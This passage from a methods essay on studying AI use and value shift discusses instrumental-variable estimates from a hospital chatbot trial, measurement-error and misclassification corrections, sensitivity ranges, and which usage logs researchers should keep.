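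That column assumes that the offer worked only through the chatbot. The hospital also sent a message encouraging patients to use the tool, and some may have prepared questions for their doctor without opening it. If one of the 4.6 points came from such preparation, the effect of use would be 21 points instead of 27. This is a serious possibility because the logs contain only about 1.25 patient messages per visit, very little conversation for such a large effect.

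The result also applies only to people who use a chatbot when offered one. Younger patients, men, people with jobs and first-time visitors were more likely to use it, and the effect on everyone else could differ. Low take-up also makes the estimate less precise, because dividing by 0.171 makes the interval almost six times as wide.

A study of value shift could encourage a randomly chosen group of people to use AI more. A reminder would be a safer instrument than a free subscription, which might also give people a different model and so change the potency of their use.

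### Why the type of error matters for the ratio

Classical error in a continuous dose doesn't bias this ratio in a large study. Suppose encouragement raises average use from 6 to 8 hours a week and shifts values by 0.10 standard deviations. The true slope is 0.10 ÷ 2, or 0.05 standard deviations per weekly hour. If people's reports are wrong by ten hours in either direction but the errors average zero in both groups, the average reports are still 6 and 8. The ratio is therefore still about 0.05, but the estimate is less precise.

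Other errors do bias the slope. If people report only half of each extra hour, the reported difference is one hour and the slope doubles to 0.10. If encouraged people exaggerate by an hour to please the researcher, the reported difference is three hours and the slope falls to 0.033.

A yes-or-no measure of use can't have classical error. Someone who uses AI can only be wrong by saying no, and someone who doesn't can only be wrong by saying yes, so the error depends on the truth. Yanagi (2018), in *Inference on Local Average Treatment Effects for Misclassified Treatment*, points out that the usual instrumental-variable estimate is therefore wrong even in very large samples. Jiang and Ding (2019), in *Measurement errors in the binary instrumental variable model*, prove by how much, provided the errors are unrelated to the offer and the outcome:

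true effect = estimated ratio × (share of users recorded as users + share of non-users recorded as non-users − 1)

For example, suppose an offer raises real use from 20% to 60% of people and shifts average values by 0.08 standard deviations. The true effect of use is then 0.08 ÷ 0.40, or 0.20 standard deviations. If the survey correctly classifies 70% of users and 90% of non-users, recorded use rises by only 24 percentage points, and the estimate becomes 0.08 ÷ 0.24, or 0.33, which is two thirds too large. The same errors would shrink the difference in an ordinary comparison of users with non-users, so measurement error can bias estimates in either direction.

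Recording users as non-users has a similar effect when the control group has no access. For 42 of the 998 visits, Chen and colleagues could not match the conversations to hospital records. They excluded these visits only from their analysis of what the chatbot wrote. If they had counted them as visits without use, the estimated effect on prescriptions would have risen from 27 points to 28.

### Reporting a range

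Often nobody knows the reliability of a measure well enough to choose one correction. Researchers can then do a sensitivity analysis, in which they repeat the correction over a range of plausible values and report all the results. Nab and Groenwold recommend stating how likely each value is. In their blood-pressure example, they assumed the error variance was between 37 and 59, with 48 most likely, and the corrected slope ranged from 1.75 to 2.38.

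For the AI survey, a slope of 0.0072 per reported hour would correspond to these slopes per true hour:

| Assumed reliability ratio | Corrected slope |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.072 |
| 0.144 | 0.050 |
| 0.20 | 0.036 |
| 0.30 | 0.024 |

Changing a half-life or content weight takes more work because it changes each person's dose by a different amount, so the researcher has to recalculate every dose and refit the model. The resulting slopes are easier to compare when stated per standard deviation of dose, since a weighted message and an unweighted one are different units.

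The invented users show how such a check can identify which choices matter. If dose is measured in messages, the advice-seeker ranks first with any half-life and any weight for neutral messages from zero to one. If it is measured in unweighted hours, the programmer ranks first. A finding that relied on these people would therefore depend more on the choice of unit than on the half-life. The researcher should name one metric, half-life and set of weights before seeing the outcomes, and report results from the alternatives as checks, including any in the opposite direction.

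### What correction cannot repair

Correcting the slope doesn't restore lost precision. Dividing the slope by 0.144 also divides its standard error by 0.144, so a result that was indistinguishable from zero stays that way. Uncertainty about the 0.144 widens the confidence interval further.

A corrected estimate can be further from the truth than an uncorrected one. In Nab and Groenwold's simulations with 125 people, the uncorrected slope had a smaller average squared error (0.015) than the slope from regression calibration (0.026), because correction removed the bias but made the estimate much more variable. *Methods for Adjusting for Covariate Measurement Error in Flexible Modeling* (Thiébaut, Perperoglou and colleagues, 2026) reports that uncorrected curves were also more accurate on average than those from regression calibration in the first five data sets of the project on curves.

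Randomly assigning access to AI removes confounding, but the other methods in this section enlarge it along with any real effect. For example, if curiosity alone produces a slope of 0.0072 on reported hours, regression calibration will turn it into 0.05.

Correcting for measurement error also can't fix a metric that counts the wrong thing. In the earlier example, where only value-laden hours mattered, correcting noisy reports of total hours would at best recover the misleading slope of −0.05.

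### A minimal record

Most of these methods depend on data that researchers can't reconstruct after a study ends. A study of AI use and value shift should keep at least the following for each person:

| Record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Time of each message | Hours under any gap rule, any half-life, and a check for use just before a questionnaire |
| Number of messages sent | A dose that doesn't depend on guesses about attention |
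| Words shown on screen | An upper limit on words read, including AI summaries in search results |
| Model version | Comparisons between people who used the same model |
| Content labels | Content-weighted doses, and separate slopes for value-laden and neutral use |
| Other AI services used | A way to tell real zeros from gaps in the log |

If the study can't log everyone, it needs complete logs for a random subsample, whose members should answer the same survey questions as everyone else. The researchers should also have people label some of the messages by hand to estimate the content classifier's error rates. Deleting the text afterwards protects participants but prevents anyone from later applying a different definition of value-laden content.
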